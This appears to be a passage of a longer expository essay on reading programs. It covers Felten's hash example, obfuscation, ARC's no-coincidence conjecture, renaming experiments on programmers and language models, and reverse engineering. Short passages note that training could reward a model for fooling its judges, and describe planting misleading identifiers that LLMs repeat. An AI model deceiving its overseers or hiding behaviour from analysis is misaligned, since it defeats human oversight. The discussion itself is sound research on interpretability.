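A tool can also avoid the theorem if it may answer "don't know". For example, a tool that tracks only the signs of numbers can prove that the sum of two positive numbers is never zero. It can't rule out zero for their difference, so it warns about a division by that difference even if the program would never divide by zero. Type checkers similarly reject some programs that would run without error.

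One can search for an input that makes a program print "Drat" by running the program on more and more inputs in rotation, a few steps at a time. The search will eventually find such an input if one exists, but otherwise it will go on forever without confirming that the program never prints the word.

Undecidability also requires programs with no limit on memory. A machine with a fixed number of states must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever, so simulating it for long enough would always show whether it stops. A single pass through a neural network is even simpler, because it takes a fixed number of operations. If a program has finitely many possible inputs, a complete table of inputs and outputs would answer every question about the function it computes. But for the board of 100 squares, a computer that tried a billion positions a second would need about 40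 trillion years to complete the table. The obstacle for bounded programs is therefore time, and it can be severe even for a program of three lines.

### A clear program with an unknown output

In 2007 a United States senator, Sam Brownback, reportedly proposed a law that would make people who rate video games play them through first. Felten (2007), in *Why Understanding Programs is Hard*, took this as a sign of a common misconception among policymakers, that one can inspect a program and figure out what it will do. The post, on the blog Freedom to Tinker, gives a three-line Python program as an example. In simplified notation it does this:

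```
first = sha(typed_input)
h = sha(first[:9])
if h[:10] == "abcdefghij": print("Drat")
```

The hash function `sha` scrambles any input into 20 bytes that look random. The program hashes its input, keeps the first nine bytes of the result and hashes those nine bytes. If the second hash begins with the ten letters from a to j, the program prints "Drat". Otherwise it prints nothing.

These lines are easy to read, but Felten, who wrote the program, didn't know whether it could ever print the word. The second hash depends only on nine bytes, or 72 bits, so there are 2⁷² cases to try, about 4.7 × 10²¹. A computer that tried a billion a second would need about 150,000 years. Felten concluded that in 2007 there was no practical way to tell. A million such computers could finish in 55 days, but nobody knows a much faster method than trying the cases, and a few more bytes would make the search impractical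 again.

An estimate takes much less computation. If the hash behaves like a random draw, each input's hash has a 2⁻⁸⁰ chance of beginning with the ten required bytes (80 bits). The expected number of successes is 2⁷² × 2⁻⁸⁰ = 2⁻⁸, or 1/256, so the program very probably never prints anything. Changing the 9 in the code to 11 would raise the number of inputs to 2⁸⁸ and the expected number of successes to 256. Some input would then almost certainly make the program print "Drat", but finding one would take about 2⁸⁰ trials, or some 38 years on the same million computers. A reader who notices the changed number can reverse the estimate without running anything.

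One might object that the word "Drat" in the text shows what the programmer had in mind. Felten's answer was a second program, which prints some characters of the hash itself, provided that the hash begins with "abcdef":

```
if h[:6] == "abcdef": print(h[6:9])
```

This version can't print "Drat", because `h[6:9]` picks out only three characters. Felten thought that nobody could tell whether this version ever prints the word either, but reading one line carefully is enough to prove that it doesn't. With `h[6:10]` the example works as intended. Printing "Drat" would again require ten particular bytes, the expected number of successes would still be 1/256, and the code would contain no trace of the word.

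In both programs the observer can recover the whole algorithm and most of the function, since nearly every input produces no output. The observer still does not know whether a very rare exception exists. The difficulty comes from the hash function, which cryptographers designed so that nobody could predict its results. They have also asked whether anyone could make a whole program unreadable in this way.

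### Obfuscation

Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it computes the same function but its code is hard to understand. Ideally, an observer could efficiently work out from the new code only what they could also work out by choosing inputs and looking at the outputs. Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program.

The proof, somewhat simplified, uses two programs that share a long random password and a long random reply. The first program, a lock, returns the reply if it receives the password, and zero otherwise. The second, a tester, takes the text of a program, runs that program on the password for a limited time, and returns 1 if the result is the reply. Someone with the text of both programs can give the lock's text to the tester and get 1. Obfuscation can't prevent this, because an obfuscated lock still returns the reply when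 it receives the password. Someone who can only run the two programs has no text to give the tester, and unless they guess the password, they can't even distinguish the lock from a program that always returns zero. A switch can combine the lock and the tester into a single program, whose code, even after obfuscation, reveals something that running the program does not.

Barak and colleagues contrived that program for the proof, so the result doesn't show that a more ordinary program must reveal anything. They also proposed a weaker goal, called indistinguishability obfuscation. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) defines it for circuits, which are networks of logic gates without loops. The obfuscated circuit must give the same output as the original for every input. If two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, it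 must also be impossible for any efficient test to distinguish their obfuscated versions.

A simple but very slow obfuscator of this kind goes through all circuits of the given size in alphabetical order and outputs the first that computes the same function as the original. Any two equivalent circuits of that size therefore produce the same output, which cannot show which of them it came from. It is much harder to get a similar effect in a practical amount of time.

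This kind of obfuscation hides the algorithm. Chalmers's two machines always print zero, one of them after a needless prime test, so they compute the same function on numbers of a fixed length. If an engineer built them as circuits, padded the simpler one to the size of the other and obfuscated both, no efficient observer could tell which had contained the prime test, though the observer could still run either circuit and see zeros. A constant or message inside a program stays hidden only if some other circuit of the same size computes the same function without revealing it.

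Early attempts to build a fast obfuscator relied on mathematical assumptions invented for the purpose, and cryptanalysts broke several of them. In 2021, Jain and colleagues published a construction that needed only four assumptions, all of which researchers had already studied for other reasons. Two concern systems of linear equations with errors, which should look random to anyone who doesn't know the solution. In one system every equation is off by a little, while in the other most equations are exact and a few are off by a random amount. The third is that one can stretch a short random string into a longer one that looks random even though each new bit depends on only a few of the old ones. The fourth is that, in certain algebraic groups, someone who sees gˣ and gʸ should be unable to distinguish gˣʸ from a random element.

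The construction's new idea was to hide the short random string in the equations with rare errors. Because the errors are rare, a small amount of extra information can correct for them. The security proof requires all four assumptions to hold even against attackers with more time than cryptographers usually allow. The result is therefore conditional, but the Alignment Research Center, which works on theoretical problems in AI safety, notes that most cryptographers believe such obfuscation is possible.

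Encryption can also hide a program's results. Wolpert considers an encrypted simulation of a universe, whose output only someone with the key can understand. An outside observer who ran the program would learn nothing about the universe it simulates. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) point out in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* that cryptography can likewise hide behaviour in a trained neural network.

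### The no-coincidence conjecture

These results leave open how often code is unreadable when nobody has obfuscated it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that if an outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For instance, if 11 per cent of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, one would expect to find an explanation, though perhaps not a proof. Eric Neyman's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, published by the Alignment Research Center in 2025, turns this idea into a precise conjecture about circuits.

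The conjecture concerns reversible circuits with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. In a reversible circuit, each gate turns different inputs into different outputs, so the circuit as a whole only shuffles the 2³ⁿ possible strings. A circuit C has the property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros. Neyman conjectures that there is a verifier V, a program that takes a circuit C and an advice string π and runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input. It must meet two conditions:

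- For every circuit C that has P, there is a string π, of length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept.
- For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no string π makes V accept.

To see why P would be an outrageous coincidence, treat a random circuit as a random shuffle. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of 2⁻ⁿ of producing an output that does too. On average 2ⁿ of them will. The probability that none does is

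(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 20, this probability is about one in 10 to the power 455,000. Neyman suggests drawing random circuits with n² layers of n gates, where each gate maps three bits to three bits. For n = 20, there are fewer than 10 to the power 70,000 ways to build such a circuit. If P occurred only by chance, we would expect no circuit of this size to have it.

Some circuits do have P. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns n final zeros into n final ones. The reason is obvious from its gates, and the conjecture amounts to a claim that every circuit with P has some such reason, which can be encoded in a short string and checked by a program.

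The verifier can accept advice that falls short of a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and shuffles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Only 2ⁿ strings of those 2n bits end in n zeros, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros, so the circuit has P with probability about 1/e, or 37 per cent. The verifier must accept every such circuit that has P. Since it may be unable to tell these from the ones that lack P, it is allowed to accept both, as long as such errors stay rare among random circuits. The advice is then closer to the estimate for Felten's program than to a proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), earlier work from the Center, calls such reasoning a heuristic argument and suggests it as an alternative to both interpretability and formal verification for analysing neural networks.

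### Objections to the conjecture

The allowance for errors matters because deciding P exactly is very hard. For any circuit that reads n bits and outputs one, one can build a reversible circuit that leaves its last n bits unchanged when the small circuit outputs 1 and flips them when it outputs 0. The reversible circuit has P if and only if the small circuit never outputs 1, and whether it ever does is Felten's question in general form. If the conjecture required 100 per cent instead of 99, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, the claim that whenever no input to a circuit gives a certain result, there is a short, quickly checkable proof of this. Most complexity theorists and the Center think that claim is false. The Center's researchers defend the weaker statement by arguing that 99 per cent of random objects look random, but not all of them do. A verifier can therefore reject typical circuits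 without deciding the hard cases.

*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), by the computer scientist Glauber De Bona, proves that, with an extra assumption about how one problem translates into another, the conjecture implies versions in which the permitted share of errors is as small as one likes. The limit on the verifier's running time can grow exponentially as that share shrinks, so the result doesn't extend to a verifier that makes no errors, and it doesn't refute the conjecture. De Bona nevertheless leans towards thinking the conjecture is false, and the Center acknowledges in a reply under *A computational no-coincidence principle* that many theoretical computer scientists do too.

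One commenter in that discussion objected that many mathematical facts are true for no reason shorter than "we checked it". If an arbitrary simple program stops after exactly 100 steps, there may be nothing more to explain. Jacob Hilton, replying for the Center, agreed that such cases need no explanation. If it takes ten bits to specify a possibility with a 1 per cent chance, there are about a thousand such possibilities, and around ten should occur by luck. The conjecture uses a property so improbable that luck shouldn't produce it in any circuit. This answers the example but relies on the disputed intuition that luck and recognisable structure are the only sources of P.

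The commenter also mentioned Gödel's speed-up theorem, which shows that some true statements have only astronomically long proofs in a given formal system. The Center replied that a reason need not be a proof. Its researchers experimented with small reversible circuits chosen at random from those that have P, and could immediately see the reason in the gates. They acknowledge that this might not hold for large circuits.

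The conjecture may be hard to prove or disprove. Neyman suspects that if it is true, it cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property P by chance. A disproof would also establish the famous conjecture that P ≠ NP, since P = NP would imply NP = coNP, which would supply a suitable verifier. In November 2026, the Alignment Research Center's list of posts included no announcement of a proof or disproof.

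Dunbar and Aaronson have tried to bring the conjecture closer to real neural networks. They first needed random networks whose outputs for different inputs are nearly independent, as they are in random reversible circuits. They proved that very wide networks with suitably scaled random weights have this property exactly when the nonlinear function in each unit averages zero over normally distributed inputs. The common function ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero, does not meet this condition. Two uncorrelated inputs have a correlation of 1/π, about 0.32, after one layer of ReLU units, and further layers push the correlation towards 1. Subtracting a constant of about 0.4 from each unit's result makes its average zero, and the S-shaped function tanh already averages zero.

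Dunbar and Aaronson's version of the conjecture uses tanh networks with n inputs, each +1 or −1, and n outputs. The supposedly rare property is that no input makes all n outputs negative. As stated, the property doesn't seem to be rare. Each of the 2ⁿ inputs has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of making every output negative, so on average one input does. If the outputs are independent, about 37 per cent of random networks have the property, far too many for a verifier that must reject 99 per cent of them. Requiring only half of the outputs to be negative would make the property rare. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true.

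### Programs that nobody set out to hide

Rice's theorem applies to ordinary software too, but its proof depends on programs like `t`, which contain an arbitrary computation whose outcome nobody knows. A payroll program seldom contains one, and its programmers usually want their colleagues to understand it. The Goldbach loop shows that a program can be hard to predict even when nobody is trying to hide anything. The difficulty there is in telling whether something ever happens, and an observer can still describe every step the loop takes.

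Learned weights are a less certain case, because nobody arranges them to be readable or unreadable. Dunbar and Aaronson think that if the conjecture is true and somebody finds an accurate verifier, this would be evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure in a network. If it is false, they think inscrutable circuits may be common and would expect to find some inside AI models. Both inferences are loose, because training doesn't pick networks at random. The conjecture also asserts only that a suitable advice string exists. It doesn't provide a way to find the string from the code, which an observer would need.

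Obfuscation illustrates this gap. If a programmer obfuscates a simple circuit, a good advice string would be the original circuit and the random choices the obfuscator made, because a verifier could rerun the obfuscator and check that the output matches. The string is short and easy to check, but no efficient observer could be expected to work it out from the obfuscated code.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* similarly concludes that analysis of a neural network's finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case if someone had obfuscated them. The Center's researchers therefore plan to watch training and record each new structure as it forms. The concern arises even without deliberate obfuscation, because training rewards a model for looking good to the people who judge it, and could reward it for fooling them.

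The same post reports that an algorithm can estimate a random network's average output from its weights more efficiently than by trying sample inputs. It approximates the distribution of values in each layer from the distribution in the layer before, starting with the inputs and ending with the output. The estimate is accurate on average over random weights, but trained weights aren't random. To correct it for a trained network, the Center needs to identify the structure that training has added, and it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to do this. David Matolcsi, a former researcher there, argues in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that merely deciding which parts of a model's behaviour an explanation of limited capacity should cover "seems extremely hard".

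The Center doesn't require its explanations to make sense to people, only to work in calculations such as estimating the probability of a rare failure. Mechanistic interpretability needs explanations that people can understand. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* says the field therefore assumes that networks contain few or no concepts that are both vital to their behaviour and beyond human understanding. The paper calls this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism but offers no argument that it is true. Neither Rice's theorem nor the results on obfuscation refutes it for networks that people train, so the evidence has to come from attempts to read particular programs.

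## Experiments in which the names are taken out of code

Most programs are full of names, and a reader who sees a function called `sort_invoices` has a good idea of what it does before reading its code. Researchers can find out how much readers learn from the names, and how much from the rest of the code, by replacing the names and asking the same questions again. The idea goes back to a complaint about AI research in the 1970s.

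### McDermott's renaming test

When McDermott wrote *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), AI researchers often gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL. McDermott objected that a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate, and may mislead "a lot of people, most prominently himself". He advised calling the loop G0034 instead, and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 implements some part of understanding. The online note *wishful mnemonics* (2023) recounts that Melanie Mitchell later listed the habit among the common fallacies in thinking about AI.

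Here is a small function of the kind McDermott had in mind:

```
def understand(sentence):
    for word in sentence:
        if word in beliefs:
            return beliefs[word]
    return None
```

And here is the same function with meaningless names:

```
def g0034(g1):
    for g2 in g1:
        if g2 in g3:
            return g3[g2]
    return None
```

Both versions go through a list, look each item up in a table, and return the entry for the first item that has one. A reader of the second version can still predict the result for any list and any table. But nothing in it suggests beliefs or understanding, and anyone who claimed the program had either would have to base the argument on a table lookup.

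Renaming doesn't remove every word from a program. If a table in the program pairs "mother" with "Tell me about your family", those words are data, and replacing them would change what the program returns. A reader of the renamed version could therefore still guess that it holds conversations.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, later described a version of the test in which the names are scrambled and a second person tries to work out what they refer to. A database containing only the statement IS-A(LIGHT, WAVES) would fail, because nobody could tell from g1(g2, g3) that g2 stands for light.

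A table of sums would do much better. Suppose a program stores all the sums of two numbers from 0 to 4, with a meaningless token in place of each number. The token for zero is the one that leaves every other token unchanged when added to it. The token for one is the only other token that is never the sum of two nonzero tokens. Adding it to itself gives two, and adding it to each new result gives three, four and five. Adding four to two, three and four then gives six, seven and eight. A reader can therefore recover the numbers from the pattern of sums, although the same table would also fit 0, 10, 20 and so on.

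Chalmers raised a related problem in 1992, before he wrote about Putnam's rock. He, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter argued that many AI programs owed their success to descriptions that people had prepared by hand. One example was the Structure-Mapping Engine, which finds analogies such as the one between the solar system and an atom. Its users described the relations in each system, such as the sun attracting a planet and the nucleus attracting an electron, and the program matched the two descriptions.

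The program would find the same analogy if someone replaced "attracts" with G0034 in both descriptions, but it could no longer match the two relations if one description used G0034 and the other G0035. The person who chose the same word for both had already noticed part of what the systems have in common. Defenders of the engine replied that matching descriptions is a process of its own and can be studied separately from how people arrive at them. Either way, consistent renaming preserves which parts of a program share a name, and that can be a large part of what its designer contributed.

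### Programmers who read renamed code

In ordinary software, names make up most of the text. Deißenböck and Pizka, in *Concise and Consistent Naming*, analysed Eclipse, a programming tool with about two million lines of Java code. They found that identifiers, the names programmers choose for variables, functions and other parts, made up 72 per cent of the characters and 33 per cent of the individual words and symbols. The character count overstates how much information the names contain, because a long name adds to it every time it recurs.

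Several researchers have tested how well programmers understand code without descriptive names. In 2006 Dawn Lawrie and colleagues asked more than 100 programmers to describe what twelve functions did. The names in the code were full words, abbreviations or single letters. Programmers gave the best descriptions with full words, but in many cases they did about as well with abbreviations.

In a 2017 experiment, Johannes Hofmeister, Janet Siegmund and Daniel Holt measured how quickly 72 professional developers found defects in short pieces of C# code. The developers were 19 per cent faster on average when the names were full words than when they were letters or abbreviations, and abbreviations gave no significant advantage over letters. The difference in tasks may explain why abbreviations helped in the other study but not in this one. An abbreviation such as `acct` can help a reader describe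 what a function is for, but finding a defect also requires following the function's steps.

Original variable names don't always help. In another 2017 experiment, Eran Avidan and Dror Feitelson gave nine professional developers six methods from production software, either with their original variable names or with letters instead. For three of the six, the original names made no significant difference. According to *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021), some of the names were so misleading that readers would have been better off with a, b and c. The sample was small, but it suggests that names can mislead readers even when the programmers who chose them presumably meant them to help.

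Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, deliberately tested misleading names. They gave 50 computer science students 75 minutes to answer twelve questions each. For each question, students read a Python or JavaScript function of fewer than 15 lines and said what it would return for a particular input. Some versions had the original variable names, some had short meaningless ones, and others had names from unrelated programs. In one version with unrelated names, a function that computes terms of a Fibonacci-like sequence was renamed `smoothArea`.

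Accuracy hardly changed. The students got 40 per cent of the answers right with the original names, 39 per cent with meaningless names and 38 per cent with misleading ones. Each figure is based on between 106 and 131 answers, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The students took an average of 140 seconds with the original code and about a minute longer with the altered versions. Names probably help more than these results suggest, because the researchers had already replaced the function names in the original version with a neutral `myFunct`.

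### Language models that predict outputs

Language models learn from code in which names usually match what the code does, so a model can infer a program's behaviour from its names without working through the code. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) gives the example of a model predicting the output of a Java program with a method named `binomialCoefficient`. The model took the textbook formula from the name instead of tracing the method's steps. Its answer was correct, but it would presumably have given the same answer if the method had contained a mistake.

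In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) gave the students' questions to seven small language models and also divided the students by experience. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, leaving out five models that scored below 25 per cent on every version.

| Reader | Original names | Meaningless names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, beginners | 34 | 27 | 26 |
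| Students, intermediate | 45 | 43 | 38 |
| Students, most experienced | 40 | 44 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 64 | 64 | 52 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45 | 44 | 34 |

The two models did about as well with meaningless names as with the original ones, but lost 11 or 12 points when the names were misleading. Each figure for the models comes from 500 runs on only 20 programs. The most experienced students did best with misleading names, where 15 of their 27 answers were right (56 per cent), against 17 of 42 with the original names. The researchers take this as a sign that experts rely on structure instead of names, which is possible, but the samples are too small to establish an improvement. All the students, including the "experts", were undergraduates.

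Larger models have also lost accuracy after renaming. *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick on programs from two collections. Names made of long strings of similar-looking characters reduced accuracy the most in six of the eight combinations of model and collection. On coding-competition programs, these names lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 83 to 69 per cent, while misleading names lowered it only to 82. Part of the loss therefore comes from confusing one variable with another and has little to do with what the names mean.

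Another reason is that familiar names seem to help a model recall a program's published answer instead of working one out. The researchers changed the inputs and counted how often a model still gave the answer for the old input. On the competition programs, GPT-4o did this 13 times with the original names and twice with misleading ones. Llama 4 Maverick did it nine times and three times, respectively.

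The same problem affects the most striking result from a newer model. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) replaced the names in short Python programs with random names from popular projects. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell only from 99.2 to 98.4 per cent, but GPT-5.2's fell from 99.2 to 75.8 per cent.

GPT-5.2's drop is weak evidence that it depends heavily on names, because its score also fell to about 80 per cent when the experimenters kept the names and changed only the inputs. It fell to 76 per cent when they kept the original programs and inputs but reworded the instructions. It reached 99 per cent only on the exact published test. GPT-5.2 had probably memorised many of the answers, and could work out the output of about three-quarters of such programs when run with default settings and asked for the answer alone. Gemini 3 Pro's result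 is more informative about names, because it shows that a model can predict outputs almost perfectly without useful names.

### Language models that say what a program is for

To say what a program is for, a model has to do more than follow the steps, which is what predicting an output requires. It also has to connect those steps with something people do, and names often make that connection. In another part of their study, Le and colleagues asked the same four models to summarise Python classes, which are groups of related functions. With the original names in place, GPT-4o described one class as the game Minesweeper, which it implements. After the researchers replaced the names, GPT-4o described the updates to a grid and to neighbouring cells line by line and did not mention Minesweeper.

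GPT-4o also acted as judge and compared every summary with a reference description. The scores below are out of 100.

| Model | Classes, original | Classes, renamed | Competition programs, original | Competition programs, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87 | 59 | 73 | 70 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86 | 66 | 78 | 78 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87 | 72 | 88 | 82 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 88 | 77 | 84 | 78 |

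The competition programs lost much less. Their variable names were usually only one or two letters long already, and the programs' purpose is often the algorithm itself. For example, a function that turns a string into a palindrome compares characters from both ends, whatever its variables are called.

The code may still have contained the information that the models missed when they scored lower on the classes. In Minesweeper, a player picks a cell, loses if it contains a mine, and otherwise sees how many neighbouring cells contain mines. The class contains these rules whatever names it uses, and someone who knows the game could recognise them. DeepSeek V3's score also fell much less than GPT-4o's on the same classes, so part of the loss was due to the model reading the code. But a class that tracks bank balances and one that tracks loyalty points might differ only in their names. A reader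 then couldn't tell which was which after renaming, as with the spring and the circuit.

Misleading names do more damage than missing ones. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, renamed functions in two ways. Some got placeholders such as `var0`, and others got names from an unrelated function. A model then saw two descriptions, one of the function in front of it and one of the function that had supplied the misleading names, and had to choose the right one. The models were fairly old by 2026:

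| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 93% | 81% | 52% |
| Llama 3 70B | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99% | 99% | 79% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99% | 99% | 76% |

Three of the four models could match a function to its description without help from its variable names, but wrong names led them to choose the wrong description in at least a fifth of cases. The fourth, GPT-3.5, did barely better than chance. In a separate test, it had to complete a function that computes the average distance of numbers from their mean. It did so correctly when the names were placeholders, but when they included `even_odd_count`, it wrote code that counted even and odd numbers instead.

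Names mattered much less when a few lines of code were enough to settle the question. Shen and colleagues asked three models to identify the type (such as number or text) of 317 variables, chosen so that the surrounding code already made the type clear. Replacing the original names with placeholders or misleading names made no statistically significant difference. This resembles Gemini 3 Pro's result on outputs, and suggests that names have the most influence when a reader must summarize many lines of code or guess their purpose.

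A model's activations also contain some information about what a variable does. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) studied five models, including versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify from the activations whether a variable counts steps, adds up a total, keeps the best value so far, or has one of eight other roles. The probes scored about 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers gave the variables neutral names, the score fell by less than 0.02.

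The models' activations therefore reflect more than a variable's name. But the researchers left other names and comments in place, which could still reveal the role. They also edited programs so that a variable no longer had its role. The probes' scores were usually lower for the edited version than for the original, but the probes still classified the variable as having its old role in about 70 per cent of cases.

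### Names as evidence

Relying on names is arguably reasonable, since programmers mostly choose them to inform their colleagues, and ignoring them discards good evidence. Deißenböck and Pizka give an example from an undergraduate exam, a function called `p` that builds a list of lists by repeatedly calling itself. Its purpose is hard to see from the code, but a reader given the name `permutation` only has to check that it fits, for instance by confirming that the function turns the list 1, 2 into the lists 1, 2 and 2, 1. Shen and colleagues likewise don't want models to ignore names, only to notice when the code contradicts them.

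An honest programmer can still leave wrong names in code. Deißenböck and Pizka point out that names become inaccurate over time because programmers change what a part does without renaming it everywhere. Avidan and Feitelson's experiment shows that names can be worse than no names, even when nobody intends to deceive. Still, in code written by honest people, names are right often enough to be worth using.

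Names lose their value when the reader wants to catch a dishonest author. Suppose that of 1,000 functions called `backup_files`, 990 copy files and ten delete them. A reader who trusts the name will be right 99 per cent of the time but will miss all ten harmful functions. A dishonest author can choose any name, so the name can't help to separate harmful functions from harmless ones, however reliable names are on average.

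Even a model that detects a false name may keep it in its output. Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, planted wrong names in two JavaScript programs, one that simulates forces between points and one that finds paths. In the first, a force that pushes points apart was named `attraction`. When the code was otherwise readable, Claude Opus 4.6 used the mathematics to correct names like this. Guzmán Lorenzo then used a tool that rearranges a program and encodes its names, and asked the model to restore readable code. The model kept wrong names in all 13 runs with the basic request.

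In 15 of 17 responses that Guzmán Lorenzo checked by hand, the model described the operation correctly in a comment or explanation but still repeated the author's label. In nine further runs, instructions to verify the names, or a warning that they might be adversarial, made no difference. A request to write a fresh implementation worked much better, leaving wrong names in at most one of five runs on the first program and in none on the second. One person designed and scored the experiment, which used only two programs and tested each readable version only once. The model also had some reason to keep the names, since it was trying to restore a text that had contained them.

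The evidence on newer models is mixed. Gemini 3 Pro hardly needed names to predict outputs, while Claude Opus 4.6 could correct false names in one task but reproduced them in another. Neither study included later models such as GPT-6 Astra. None of these experiments tested whether recent models, when describing a program's purpose, still follow misleading names as closely as GPT-3.5 did.

A cautious reader can remove a program's names before reading it. Compilers discard many names from shipped software, and experimenters can do something similar to a neural network by reordering its output labels. In the test by Shen and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's score did not drop when placeholders replaced the names, but it fell 23 points when false names did, so removing the names from misleadingly named code would have improved its score. Warning models about altered names, or having them rename the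 code before summarising it, narrowed the gap but did not close it. The researchers caution that placeholders also remove useful information. To use both kinds of evidence, a reader can first describe the program from the renamed version, then compare that description with the original names. A mismatch would reveal a mistake or a deception, but not which.

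## Reverse engineering of machines, chips and shipped software

Reverse engineers usually have no original to check their conclusions against, unlike experimenters who remove the names from a program and keep the original. They study machines whose makers are long dead or products whose makers keep the design secret, so they need another way to tell whether they have understood them.

### A machine with two-thirds of its parts missing

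The Antikythera mechanism is an ancient Greek calculating machine made of bronze gears, discovered in 1901. *A Model of the Cosmos in the ancient Greek Antikythera Mechanism* (Freeth, Higgon and colleagues, 2021) estimates that about a third of it survives, in 82 fragments that include 30 corroded gearwheels. X-ray scans in 2005 revealed thousands of tiny letters inside the fragments and showed how the back of the machine worked.

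If a gear with 64 teeth drives one with 38, each turn of the first produces 64/38 turns of the other. In one surviving train, the 38-tooth gear shares an axle with a 48-tooth gear, which drives one with 24. The 24-tooth gear shares its axle with a 127-tooth gear, which drives one with 32. A single turn at the start of the train therefore produces

64/38 × 48/24 × 127/32 = 254/19 ≈ 13.3684

turns at the end. Anyone who can count teeth can work this out, and the ratio is as much a regularity of the machine as the 314-pass period is of the two-line oscillator.

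Nothing in the calculation refers to the sky, but an astronomer would know that the Moon takes about 27.3216 days to circle the zodiac, so it goes round 13.3683 times in a year of 365.2422 days. If the first gear turns once a year, the last one follows the Moon's average position. It gains about a twentieth of a degree a year, so it would take about nine years to get ahead by the Moon's width.

The oscillator fitted springs and circuits equally well because both can have the same period. But few things other than the Moon come to mind that go round 13.3684 times while the Sun, or something else, goes round once. For a reader who knows some astronomy, the gears alone are therefore good evidence of what the machine modelled. The tooth counts add to this evidence because 127 is prime, so a train of simple gears can produce 254/19 only if one of them has 127 teeth or a multiple of 127, and a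 maker would be unlikely to choose such an awkward number without a special reason.

Corrosion complicates this argument. A gear with 128 teeth instead of 127 would put the pointer 38 degrees ahead of the Moon after a year, so a researcher with a damaged gear could use the Moon's motion to choose between the two counts. But the exact fit would then no longer be independent evidence that the gear represented the Moon's motion. Other parts of the machine help identify the gear, including a dial on the back, which is a calendar based on the same 19-year cycle. In 19 years the Moon circles the zodiac 254 times and the Sun 19 times, so the Moon overtakes the Sun 254 − 19 = 235 times, which makes 235 months from new moon to new moon.

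The gears for the planets are missing. Marks on the main drive wheel suggest that it once carried a complex set of further gears, but the marks don't show which planets these gears followed or how. Much of that information comes from the inscriptions. The text on the back cover, which Freeth and colleagues call a user manual, names the planets in order and describes the little spheres that represented them on the front of the machine. The front cover lists the planets' cycles, with the number 462 in the section on Venus and 442 in the section on Saturn.

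These numbers make sense as solutions to an engineering problem. Babylonian astronomers knew that Venus repeats its motion relative to the Sun 720 times in 1,151 years, but 1,151 is prime, so that ratio would have required a gear with 1,151 teeth, too many to fit in the machine. Doubling this figure and adding the rougher Babylonian one of 5 cycles in 8 years gives 1,445 cycles in 2,310 years, which simplifies to 289 in 462. The ratio 462/289 differs from 1,151/720 by about 0.000005, and small gears can produce it because 289 is 17² and 462 is 2 × 3 × 7 × 11.

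Freeth and colleagues combined other Babylonian figures in the same way to find the cycles for the planets whose numbers are illegible. They kept only ratios that were accurate, had no prime factor above 100, and allowed several planets to share a gear. This left one candidate each for Mercury and Mars, and three for Jupiter, two of which they rejected on further grounds. The procedure also yields the known numbers for Venus and Saturn, but this is a weak test because the team designed it with those numbers in mind. The planetary gears in their model remain hypothetical, and they acknowledge that there is no direct physical evidence for one of its pointers, which shows where the Moon's path crosses the Sun's.

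*Eclipse Prediction on the Ancient Greek Astronomical Calculating Machine* (Freeth, 2014) describes a spiral dial that covers 223 months, a period after which eclipses recur. Gears move a pointer along the dial, and symbols written on the dial give the type and time of each eclipse. An astronomer who had only the gears could recognise the cycle but could not read any of the predictions from them.

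### A processor studied like a brain

The MOS 6502 processor ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical chip ran an early Atari games console. The Visual6502 team removed the casing from a 6502, photographed the silicon under a microscope, and worked out how its 3,510 transistors are connected. A simulator based on this wiring reproduces the voltage on every wire accurately enough to run several of the old games. The wiring therefore contains all the information about the chip needed to predict what it will do.

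In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether the usual methods of neuroscience could turn this information into an explanation. Nobody has a complete account of a brain against which to check the findings of these methods, but engineers understand the 6502 at every level. The chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, then moves numbers between small stores called registers or combines them in an arithmetic unit. A useful method should bring a researcher closer to that description.

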